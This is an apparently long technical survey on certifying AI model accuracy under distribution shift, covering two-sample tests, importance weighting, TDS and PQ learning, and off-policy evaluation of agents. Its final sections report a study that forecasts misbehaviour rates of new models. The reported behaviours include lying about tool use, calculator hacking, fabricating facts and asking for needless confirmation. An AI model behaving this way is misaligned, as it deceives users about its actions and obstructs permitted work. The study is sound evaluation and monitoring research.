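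In one of the earlier experiments suggesting that dimension hardly matters, the centres of the two distributions differed in every coordinate, so each added dimension brought more evidence of a difference. Reddi and colleagues consider it fairer to hold the divergence constant as dimension grows, though they say their examples don't settle the general question. Both cases probably occur with prompts. Switching from English to Polish is likely to change much of a prompt's embedding, whereas changing "two weeks" to "three weeks" may barely change it.

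Lower power makes an ordinary two-sample test easier to pass. Equivalence testing doesn't automatically fix this, because its margin is in units of MMD. In the example above, MMD is about 0.18 with 10 dimensions and 0.02 with 1,000. With a fixed margin of 0.05 and enough data, the same shift would fail the equivalence test in 10 dimensions and pass it in 1,000. A margin chosen for one embedding therefore can't be reused for another.

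Related tests can fail more completely. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) finds that a popular distance-based test for dependence between two high-dimensional sets of variables has only trivial power when the dependence is nonlinear and the components are uncorrelated.

### Overlap becomes a strong assumption

Reweighting requires overlap, which is harder to satisfy with more features. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem for comparisons of treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to validation and deployment prompts. Analysts often add features to make conditional transportability more believable, but the more they add, the more easily a classifier can tell which population a prompt came from, and the more extreme the importance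 weights become.

Their results concern strict overlap, which requires the chance that a prompt came from validation, given its features, to stay between η and 1 − η. (This η is unrelated to the tilt in the sensitivity analysis.) If the pool contains equal numbers from each population and η = 0.1, every importance weight lies between 1/9 and 9. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the average difference between the two populations' feature means is then at most

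√(v/p) × √( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ),

where p is the number of features and v is the largest variance in any direction of the feature space. For independent yes/no features, v is at most 0.25. The average share of "yes" answers can therefore differ by at most 21 percentage points with 40 features, and by 4 points with 1,000. For bell-shaped features, a single feature with different means is enough to violate strict overlap, because the weights grow without limit in the tails.

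High accuracy in classifying prompts by source is a warning sign for the deployer. Under strict overlap, no classifier can identify a prompt's source with accuracy above 1 − η, so 99% accuracy on fresh prompts from a balanced pool implies that η is at most about 0.01. Some prompts must then have weights of roughly 99 or more, or 1/99 or less. A common remedy is to drop the prompts with extreme weights, but D'Amour and colleagues show that the share kept is at most (1 − accuracy)/η. At 99% accuracy, keeping only prompts with weights between 1/9 and 9 (η = 0.1) means discarding at least 90% of the pool. The certificate would then cover only the deployment inputs that remain.

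Low accuracy doesn't prove overlap, however. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that overlap is testable in principle but hard to test when there are many features.

### The effective sample size on embeddings

Small shifts in many features can ruin a reweighted forecast even when no single feature looks alarming. For large samples, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared weight, and that average equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the populations. Canonne gives a product rule for independent features:

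1 + χ² = (1 + χ₁²) × (1 + χ₂²) × … × (1 + χ_p²).

Suppose each feature is "yes" for 50% of validation prompts and 60% of deployment prompts. Each factor is then 1.04. With 10 such features, the developer's 2,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 1,350. With 40 features it is about 420, with 100 it is about 40, and with 200 the formula gives less than one. Kish's formula, applied to an actual sample, can't give less than one, so it would overstate the effective sample size in the last case. The prompts with the largest weights would probably be missing from the sample.

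Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The coordinates are correlated, so the product rule doesn't apply directly, but fitting the weights is also a problem. Suppose an embedding has 3,072 coordinates and the two pooled sets contain 3,000 prompts. A linear classifier can generally separate the sets perfectly, even if they came from randomly splitting one set, so the estimated weights are meaningless.

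Analysts therefore constrain the classifier or compress the embedding, as Guerdan and colleagues did by reducing theirs to 15 numbers. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), a study of how to compare language models, also compressed question embeddings before estimating weights. It reweighted clinical knowledge questions to resemble college medicine questions, and the resulting model comparisons closely matched those computed directly on the college medicine questions. This result is encouraging for moderate shifts between related topics. The compressed embeddings for clinical knowledge and medical genetics were much more distinct, which leaves less of the overlap that reweighting needs.

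### What a match on an embedding certifies

Compression also makes two-sample tests practical, because comparing four topic labels, 15 coordinates or a few hundred clusters takes far less data than comparing 1.1 trillion combinations. But a match between compressed prompts is weaker than a match between the prompts themselves.

Applying the same function to two sets of data can't increase the total variation distance between their distributions. Canonne lists this result, the data-processing inequality, among the basic properties of that distance. A difference between two sets of embeddings therefore implies a difference between the prompts, but the prompt distributions can be as far apart as possible even when the embedding distributions match.

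Two sets of prompts show how much this can matter. An assistant answers questions about returns under a 14-day refund window, but it ignores the dates and always says yes. Every prompt in set A follows the pattern "I bought the lamp 10 days ago and the rug 20 days ago. Can I return the lamp?", with a different pair of products each time. Set B contains the same prompts with the two numbers swapped. The assistant is right about every prompt in set A and wrong about every prompt in set B.

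Suppose the embedding is the average of a prompt's word vectors, which ignores word order. Each prompt in A matches a prompt in B with exactly the same words, so the two have the same embedding. No two-sample test on the embeddings could distinguish the sets, however many prompts they contained. All the importance weights would be 1 and the effective sample size would equal the actual sample size, yet the error would rise from 0% to 100%.

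Modern embedding models use word order, so they would normally give the twins different vectors. But the difference is likely to be small compared with the differences between topics, and compression discards small differences to keep large ones. A clustering would probably put both twins in the same cluster, and a topic classifier would label both "billing". An embedding that kept every prompt distinct would avoid the problem, but the certifier would again have to test in the full space.

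When the embeddings have the same distribution in both populations, any gap in error comes entirely from conditional shift, so a certificate still needs conditional transportability given the embedding alone. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats whatever a numerical representation loses as an omitted variable and uses its strength to derive bounds on a model's performance. With these bounds, the problem can at least be quantified in the certificate. The deployer would still need a reason to believe that the omitted information is weak, and the refund example suggests that a single pair of numbers can be decisive.

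### Why real prompts may be easier

The sample sizes above are for the worst case, and real text is far from uniformly spread over a trillion combinations. *Testing Bayesian Networks* says that worst cases are often unlikely to arise in real data. But Canonne, who co-wrote that paper, calls the worst cases for most testing tasks "quite natural" and likely to occur in practice in his later survey. For prompts, worst cases seem unlikely when testing broad topics but likely when testing exact wording.

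Canonne and colleagues give a more encouraging result. When one of the two distributions is known, the number of samples a tolerant test needs depends on how concentrated that distribution is after its rarest outcomes are excluded. If 500 combinations of features account for 95% of the developer's prompts, a few thousand messages could be enough, even though a trillion combinations are possible. But the excluded 5% of prompts can add as much as five percentage points of error, and non-English prompts, on which the assistant did worst, made up exactly 5% of the developer's validation set.

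Large shifts in real prompts are also easy to detect. With only 1,000 prompts on each side, Seegmiller and Preum could clearly distinguish shifts between locations from differences between random splits. Proving that no shift remains is much harder than detecting one that large.

The overlap results have exceptions too. D'Amour and colleagues' limit on mean differences shrinks only if the variance is spread over many directions. If a few underlying factors, such as language and topic, account for most of the variation in the prompts, v grows with p and the limit may not shrink. And if a short summary of the features captures everything that distinguishes the populations, overlap in the summary implies overlap in the full set of features. A retailer whose prompts differed from the developer's only in the share of each language could check overlap on language alone.

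The most helpful exception for a certificate is that validation and deployment inputs have to overlap only in prediction error modifiers, the features that affect the model's expected error. D'Amour and colleagues describe a prognostic score, which summarizes everything the features reveal about the outcome, and note that overlap in this score can replace overlap in all the features. For the assistant, an ideal score would be each prompt's true chance of a wrong answer.

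Learning such a score requires labels, which come from validation. In the refund example, a developer that had tested only prompts like those in set A would have seen no errors, and its score would predict none in set B. If it had tested both sets, it could have learned the right score, but only from features that record which date belongs to which product. Using the score in deployment also depends on conditional transportability.

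When a model is simple enough, researchers can work out mathematically which properties of the inputs have to match. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves that, for some classes of classifier, checking only limited properties of the new inputs is enough to guarantee a bound on error. This avoids the exponential resources that a general test needs.

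## Procedures that accept or reject with an error guarantee

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), a framework from Klivans and colleagues, is probably the closest formal counterpart of a certificate. A TDS procedure receives labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q, and either rejects or outputs a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error on Q. It only has to rule out differences between P and Q that could mislead a classifier of a known, simple kind.

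### Soundness and completeness

The certifier starts by choosing a class of rules, such as short decision trees. In the simplest version, it assumes that one rule in the class gives the correct label for every input in both populations. A TDS procedure then has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- **Soundness.** If the procedure accepts, its classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
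- **Completeness.** If the inputs in P and Q have the same distribution, the procedure accepts.

Soundness protects users under every possible Q, even one that an adversary has chosen. A procedure that always rejected would be sound, so the definition also requires completeness. But completeness covers only a deployment whose distribution exactly matches the validation distribution, so a procedure could meet both conditions and still reject every real deployer.

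The assumption of a single correct rule excludes conditional shift. If the retailer's 14-day refund window makes some of the old labels wrong, no single rule is correct for both populations.

### Matching low-degree moments

The most general algorithm in the paper compares moments, which are averages of products of features. If the features are yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, a moment is the share of inputs that have certain features together, such as being in Polish and mentioning a refund. Its degree is the number of features in the product. The algorithm has three steps:

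1. Estimate all moments of Q up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of them is too far from the same moment of P.
3. Otherwise, find the polynomial of degree k that best fits the labels from P, and classify each new input by the polynomial's sign.

This limited check can be enough for short decision trees. Suppose each message has 40 yes/no features, and the correct label comes from a tree that tests one feature and then a second one chosen by the first answer. A learned tree of the same depth also tests two features of each message. Whether the two trees disagree about a message therefore depends on at most four features, and the learned tree's error rate is a sum of frequencies of combinations of values of at most four features. If these frequencies are the same in P and Q, so is the error rate, even if the populations differ in other ways. There are about 102,000 moments of degree four or less,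 compared with 1.1 trillion combinations of all 40 features.

Most rules are not exactly polynomials, so the proof "sandwiches" each rule between two polynomials, one never below it and one never above it, with a small average squared gap between them under P. This ordering holds for every input, so it also holds under Q. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. For example, if the difference is 1 + x, its square is 1 + 2x + x², whose average depends only on the averages of x and x². Matching moments therefore keep the gap small under Q and the fitted polynomial close to the correct rule. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) had already used moments to check a learner's assumptions about its data when there is no shift.

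This works for decision trees, small logical formulas and combinations of a few linear rules if P is uniform over yes/no features. For the linear rules, P can also be Gaussian. But for 40 features and k = 2, the general theorem's tolerance for each moment is less than a trillionth, and estimating moments that precisely would take more than 10²³ messages. A direct analysis shows that short trees need far fewer (see the discrepancy bound below).

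### Checking the region of doubt

Klivans and colleagues' disagreement-region method suits cases where the labelled data determine the correct rule almost exactly. Their main example is a halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. With two features and a threshold of zero, the boundary is a straight line through the origin.

Suppose the labelled data show that the true line is within one degree of the learned one. The two lines can then classify an input differently only if it lies within one degree of the learned line. That region covers four of the 360 degrees around the origin, or 1.1% of a population spread evenly in all directions. The certifier measures the share of deployment inputs that fall there. If the share is 1.1%, the classifier's error is at most 1.1%. If the share is 20%, the certifier rejects, although the classifier might be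 right about all of them.

This check can accept populations that look very different from P, as long as few of their inputs are near the boundary. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar test for intersections of halfspaces. The test checks that few inputs lie near the learned boundary or very far from the centre, and it accepts some populations with several clusters or many extreme values.

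The method fails when one label is so rare that the sample from P contains no example of it. The data then provide almost no information about where the boundary lies, the region of doubt covers much of the space, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues solve this by using moments to check that the rare label is also rare in Q. A deployer faces a similar problem with a failure that never occurred in validation, and can ignore it only if there is some way to limit how common the inputs that trigger it will be.

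### The discrepancy bound

An older approach bounds the error on Q without a decision to accept or reject. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard version that holds for any classifier h and any class of rules:

R_Q ≤ R_P + λ + disc.

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single rule in the class achieves. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest increase from P to Q in how often h disagrees with a rule in the class.

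To prove the bound, let f be the rule that achieves λ. On Q, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong. The rate of disagreement on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most disc. On P, h and f can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most R_P plus f's error on P. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Validation supplies R_P, and a certifier can estimate disc from unlabelled inputs alone. For example, there are fewer than a million trees of the kind described above, so about 91,000 inputs from each population are enough to estimate h's disagreement with every tree to within one percentage point in each population, with 95% confidence. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies the general problem of detecting only the differences visible to a limited set of rules. Such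 a test needs far fewer samples than one that has to detect any difference.

The set of rules can be very large. By the same calculation, about 3.5 million inputs from each population would be enough for every yes/no rule that a 1,000-bit program can express. But there are 2^1000 such programs, so no computer could check them one by one. Known methods for computing discrepancy take exponential time even for halfspaces.

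Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the search by comparing Chow parameters, each of which is the average product of the classifier's output and a few features. For a classifier that approves or refuses requests, one Chow parameter reflects how often it approves Polish-language requests that mention a refund. When the rules have suitable sandwiching polynomials, a close match on all low-degree Chow parameters guarantees a small discrepancy.

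This test is closer to what a retailer needs than a procedure that outputs its own classifier. The tester only has to run the given classifier on inputs, so the classifier can be any kind, including a neural network. One party can train it and another can test it. But no test on unlabelled inputs can estimate λ.

### Error that no procedure can remove

For most real tasks no simple rule is right about every input, so any guarantee has to allow for λ. Klivans and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which P and Q have identical inputs, but every input has the opposite label in Q. The procedure has to accept because the inputs match and, as with retailers A and B, the available data are the same as if nothing had changed. Yet a classifier that is right about everything in P is wrong about everything in Q. Here λ is 100%, because every rule is wrong about each input in one population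 or the other.

Later work has brought the guarantee closer to λ. Suppose the best joint rule has an error of 1% on P and 2% on Q, so λ is 3%, and no rule in the class has a lower error on P. Klivans and colleagues' general moment-matching theorem limits the error on Q to 32λ + ε, which is 96% plus ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2024 theorem limits it to λ plus the best error on P, or 4%, plus a small term. Stavropoulos reduces this to 3% plus ε with a stricter requirement on the classifier, which may disagree with each rule in the class on Q only about as often as that rule errs on P.

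These percentages can't go on a certificate until someone has justified the value of λ, which depends on labels that nobody has collected. The improvement from 32λ to λ therefore helps only a deployer that already has good reason to think one simple rule works in both populations.

### Abstaining on some inputs

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the classifier refuse individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole deployment. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) describes a learner that again has labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q. It outputs a classifier and a selector, which decides which inputs the classifier will answer. The classifier may give wrong answers on at most a share ε of all inputs from Q, and the selector may refuse at most a share ε of inputs from P.

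The selector therefore refuses at most TV + ε of Q's inputs, as Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024). If the retailer's messages differed from the developer's only in the mix of categories, TV would be 0.30. With ε at 2%, staff would have to handle at most 32% of messages.

The error limit in PQ learning is easy to misread because it is a share of all inputs, including refused ones. If the selector answers 10% of inputs and 2% of all inputs are answered incorrectly, 20% of the answers are wrong. A certificate based on PQ learning should therefore also state the error rate among answered inputs.

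PQ learning becomes much more costly when no rule is perfect. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, limit the share of Q's inputs that are answered wrongly to

(joint rule's error on Q) + (joint rule's error on P + best error on P) / ρ + ε,

where ρ is the largest share of P's inputs that the selector may refuse. With the error rates from the example above, a ρ of 10% gives a limit of 2% + 2%/0.1, or 22%, plus ε. Raising ρ to 50% lowers the limit to 6%, but then the selector may refuse half of the inputs that resemble validation. Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. In some simple cases with a joint rule that errs on 1% of P, either the error or the refusal rate must be on the order of 10%.

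*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing single inputs is computationally equivalent to rejecting a whole population if nothing is assumed about P, even though refusing single inputs seems harder. When a TDS procedure rejects, it has found at least a weak way to distinguish P from Q. The paper's algorithm combines many of these weak distinguishers to divide the inputs into regions, then refuses the regions where most inputs come from Q.

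Researchers already had strong reasons to think that PQ learning is intractable for halfspaces without assumptions about P, and the equivalence extends those reasons to TDS learning. Halfspaces become tractable again if the learner can request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees Q. A developer that writes its own test prompts and pays reviewers to grade them can do something similar, though the result has been proved only for halfspaces.

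### Accepting small shifts

The moment-matching test can reject a deployment over a tiny difference. Suppose a feature has a mean square of 1 in P. In Q, 0.1% of inputs have a value of 100 for that feature, and the rest are distributed as in P. The mean square in Q is then about 11, so the test rejects, although the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.001.

Goel and colleagues' "tolerant" version removes outliers before it tests. It repeatedly looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger in Q than in P, then discards the inputs where the polynomial is largest, because nearly all of those are outliers. It checks only that the average squares in Q aren't too large, instead of requiring moments to match in both directions. It accepts any Q within total variation distance of order ε of P. Iterative Chow filtering, the 2026 method, extends tolerance to more classes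 of rules by using the classifier's outputs as well as the inputs to decide what to discard.

A tolerance of order ε is still small. At any useful ε, the retailer's distance of 0.30 would far exceed it, and so would the router manufacturer's 0.70, even though the accuracy of the manufacturer's model barely changes. The boundary test for intersections of halfspaces can accept shifts that large, but it requires much more specific knowledge of the correct rule.

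### Running time and neural networks

The algorithms behind these theorems are efficient only for some classes, and label noise can make them much slower. For halfspaces with d features and a Gaussian P, Klivans and colleagues' algorithm takes d^O(log 1/ε) steps if some halfspace classifies both populations perfectly, and about d^O(1/ε²) if none does. With 40 features, an ε of 10% and the hidden constants set to one, these are about 5,000 steps and 10¹⁶⁰ steps. Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of algorithms needs at least d^Ω(1/ε) steps to meet his stronger guarantee, or about 10¹⁶ under the same assumptions. The constants could change all three figures greatly, but noise clearly makes the problem much harder.

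Other classes, such as monotone rules, need too much data. A rule is monotone if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never turn a positive label negative. Klivans and colleagues show that for large d, any TDS procedure for these rules needs at least 2^(0.04d) samples from P or from Q, even without noise. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion samples. The same lower bound holds for convex sets. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* gives the intuition for such bounds when there is no shift. With only a small sample, a tester can't distinguish P from a long but finite list of inputs drawn from P, and a rich enough class can fit nearly random labels on that list.

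*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to neural networks that output a number. It bounds the root-mean-square error on Q by the best error on P plus λ plus ε. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the procedure runs in polynomial time if P's inputs are bounded and polynomials of those inputs rarely take extreme values. Q's inputs can be anything, but its labels need some limit on their size, and the paper proves that a condition of this kind is necessary.

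Deeper networks require far more computation. For a general class of networks with k units in the first hidden layer and depth t, the running time includes a factor of roughly 2^(k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε). With 100 units, a depth of 3 and an ε of 0.1, the exponent is 40,000, ignoring constants, and each extra layer doubles the exponent.

### What separates these theorems from a language model

The neural network in the 2025 theorem describes the correct answers rather than the deployed model, so the result doesn't cover language models merely because they are neural networks. The main obstacle to covering them is that the correct answers must follow a simple rule, at least approximately. Model size is less of an obstacle, because the Chow-parameter test already allows a deployed model of any complexity.

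To apply the discrepancy bound to the support assistant, let the label on each prompt be whether the assistant's answer is right, and let h be the constant prediction "right". The error of h is then the assistant's own error rate, and the class needs a rule that predicts which answers will be wrong. Suppose the rules can use only the four categories of prompt. The assistant is right more than half the time in every category, so if that remains true at the retailer, the best joint rule also predicts "right" every time. Its joint error λ is 8.15% + R_Q, and the bound becomes

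R_Q ≤ 8.15% + 8.15% + R_Q + disc.

This bound is true but useless, because R_Q appears on both sides. A useful bound needs a rule that identifies individual wrong answers with very few mistakes in both populations. Nobody has such a rule for a general-purpose language model. A developer with such a rule could use it to block most of the wrong answers.

The proofs also rely on mathematical properties of P, such as being Gaussian or uniform over yes/no features, and nobody has a comparable description of customers' messages. Converting the messages to embeddings doesn't supply one, and any information the embedding loses can increase λ.

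A developer could partly avoid this problem by designing P, building validation prompts from 40 independent yes/no choices, such as whether the customer is new or mentions a refund, so that these features were uniformly distributed by construction. The theorems would then apply if those features almost determined whether the model's answer was right. That might be realistic for a small classifier that routes structured forms, but in free text, wording that the features don't capture can affect the answer too much.

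## Conversations and agents that shape their own inputs

Every method so far assumes that the system doesn't affect its inputs. That is true of a customer's opening message, but her second message depends on the assistant's reply. For an agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, most inputs result from its own earlier actions. Q then depends partly on the system that the deployer wants to certify. The deployer therefore needs to compare populations of trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and tool results in one conversation or agent run.

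### How replies and tool calls change later inputs

Suppose a customer writes, "I want to return a lamp." In validation, the assistant explained the refund policy, and most customers then asked about it. In deployment, the retailer's system prompt tells the assistant to ask for an order number first. Some customers send the number, some say they have lost it, and some complain about the question. The mix of second messages has changed, even if the customers and their opening messages are the same as in validation.

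If staff or an older chatbot used to answer the retailer's customers, every customer message after the first in each logged conversation is a response to what the staff or chatbot wrote. The transport formula requires the mix of inputs that the new assistant will receive, and for later messages nobody can observe that mix until the assistant is running.

Tools can make the effect last longer. If the assistant wrongly refunds an order, the order system records the refund, and the next lookup returns an input that exists only because of the mistake. The chance of at least one error also grows with the length of the conversation. If each reply independently has a 96% chance of being right, only 66% of ten-reply conversations will be free of errors. A certificate therefore has to state whether its accuracy figure is per reply or per conversation.

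Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behaviour as a function of the model, its scaffolding (such as prompts, memory and tools) and the context of use. They imagine two clinical assistants built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies. They would handle a drug interaction question differently, but no test of the model alone could distinguish them. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, a prompt that told models to help users check their answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A developer therefore can't assume that a system prompt will affect one model the way it affected another.

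### Weights along a trajectory

In principle, importance weights can correct for all of this. Let h_t be everything that happened before step t, x_t the message or tool result that arrives at that step, and a_t the system's response. The probability of a trajectory is

Π e(x_t | h_t) × π(a_t | h_t, x_t),

where the product runs over all steps. Here e describes the environment, meaning the users and tools, and π is the system's policy, its chance of giving each possible response. The importance weight of a whole trajectory is its probability in Q divided by its probability in P:

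w = Π [ e_Q(x_t | h_t) / e_P(x_t | h_t) ] × [ π_Q(a_t | h_t, x_t) / π_P(a_t | h_t, x_t) ].

If the retailer keeps the model, its settings and its system prompt fixed, every π ratio equals 1 and only differences between customers or tools remain. If a developer replaces the model but keeps the same users and tools, the e ratios cancel, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Off-policy evaluation uses one system's logs to estimate how another would perform, and it mostly deals with a change of policy.

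The ratios for the steps in a run are multiplied together. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that the variance of the resulting estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a run is the product of the average squared weights of its steps, as with independent features. The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by that product. The table shows the effective sample size for 10,000 logged runs.

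| Steps per run | Effective runs if each step's squared weight averages 1.01 | Effective runs if it averages 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,901 | 9,091 |
| 10 | 9,053 | 3,855 |
| 50 | 6,080 | 85 |
| 100 | 3,697 | less than 1 |
| 300 | 505 | less than 1 |

A moderate change in behaviour can produce an average of 1.1. This happens if the logged agent chose each of two actions half the time at every step and the new agent picks one of them 66% of the time. After 50 steps, the median run has a weight of only about 0.07, and the few runs with very large weights dominate the estimate. If the new agent picks that action 55% of the time, the average is 1.01. Steps in real logs are not independent, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

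Differences that have no effect on the outcome still increase the variance, as with weighting on the hour of the day. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) examines a training run on multi-turn search tasks. Shortly before the run collapsed, the weights varied widely on tokens that affected only the format of the output. The analyst also needs to know how likely the old system was to give each response. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* treats those probabilities as unavailable, because logs may mix several models, prompts and versions.

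*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often the new and logged agents reach each state. This helps when many routes lead to the same state, such as "order found, refund not yet issued". If the state is the full text of the conversation, only one route leads to it, and the weight is the same long product as before. A shorter description avoids this, but it must include everything that affects what happens next. Even then, the estimate is imprecise if the new agent often visits states that the logged agent rarely reached (*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, 2026).

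Another option is to make a weaker claim. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn as a separate decision, given the conversation so far. It caps the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, and does not claim an unbiased estimate over the whole course of coaching. The weights stay manageable because the method does not account for how different early replies would have changed the later messages.

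A pilot avoids the need for weights. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant handle a random share of its real conversations and reviewers judge each conversation as a whole. Each conversation counts as one case, so about 540 verdicts still give a margin of error of three percentage points near 85% accuracy, however many turns the conversations have. But real customers experience the errors before there is a certificate. That may be acceptable for a refund assistant, but a developer can't responsibly run a pilot to find out whether an unreleased model does serious harm.

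### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests a way to forecast behaviour without exposing users to the new model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent traffic with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
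3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

Since the new model writes the reply, that step needs no weight. But the prefix contains the old model's replies, so the forecast leaves out how the new model would have affected the conversation up to that point. The researchers call this a single-turn approximation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

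The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the final reply in each conversation.

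The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence, because the researchers registered them and the statistical tests before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They registered an initial set of forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation after the release and registered a final set. The analyses of the earlier models were retrospective.

The procedure samples messages, so long conversations count for more. If one conversation in ten has 22 replies and the rest have two, the long ones contain 55% of all replies. To certify a rate per customer, a deployer would have to sample differently.

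### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three changes of model, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so they predicted no change. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts for 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the evidence comes from only nine categories.

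The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, generally to within a factor of two to five. Across 60 combinations of model and category, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation, though, because actual rates ranged from below one to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, and common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common.

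The previous-rate baseline, which assumes each rate stays where it was for the last model, is a harder comparison. The simulation did better than this baseline on 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the larger successes and failures, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 actual | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
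| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count, so a few common categories largely determine the average. The simulation would have beaten the baseline if the category for fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by much more if the category for lying about tools were excluded. Twenty categories from one release are too few to settle which method is better overall. The simulation did better than the baseline on eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only three of the nine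 that changed less. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether it will.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The simulation was more successful with the first appearance of the same behaviour, in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

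These results also show that a certificate for rare harms needs a margin expressed as a ratio, such as "no more than twice the validated rate", or a limit on the rate itself. The highest rate for GPT-5.4, for fabricated facts, was about 0.3%. With a margin of two percentage points, every forecast would count as a match, and so would a forecast of zero for every category.

### Where the errors came from

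The researchers split the errors by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic and on prefixes from its own traffic. Comparing the two sets of replies isolates the effect of using old conversations. Comparing the replies to its own prefixes with its real replies isolates the effect of the simulated environment. The split is only possible after release, because it requires the new model's traffic.

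A difference between prefixes is covariate shift, and an unfaithful environment produces conditional shift. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one that serves real users, which they have since fixed.

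Old prefixes had at most a 2.5-fold effect, which suggests that inputs shaped by the model are a smaller problem here than the calculation for 50-step runs might imply. That figure combines the effects of changes in users and of GPT-5.4 having written the earlier replies. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product, and a different kind of assistant could change conversations much more. The method is also likely to be weak on behaviour that builds up over many turns. This would fit the forecast for emotional reliance, which was three times too low, although an unfaithful environment could produce the same error.

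### Public conversations and coding agents

An outside auditor rarely has access to a company's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance. Outside auditors also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

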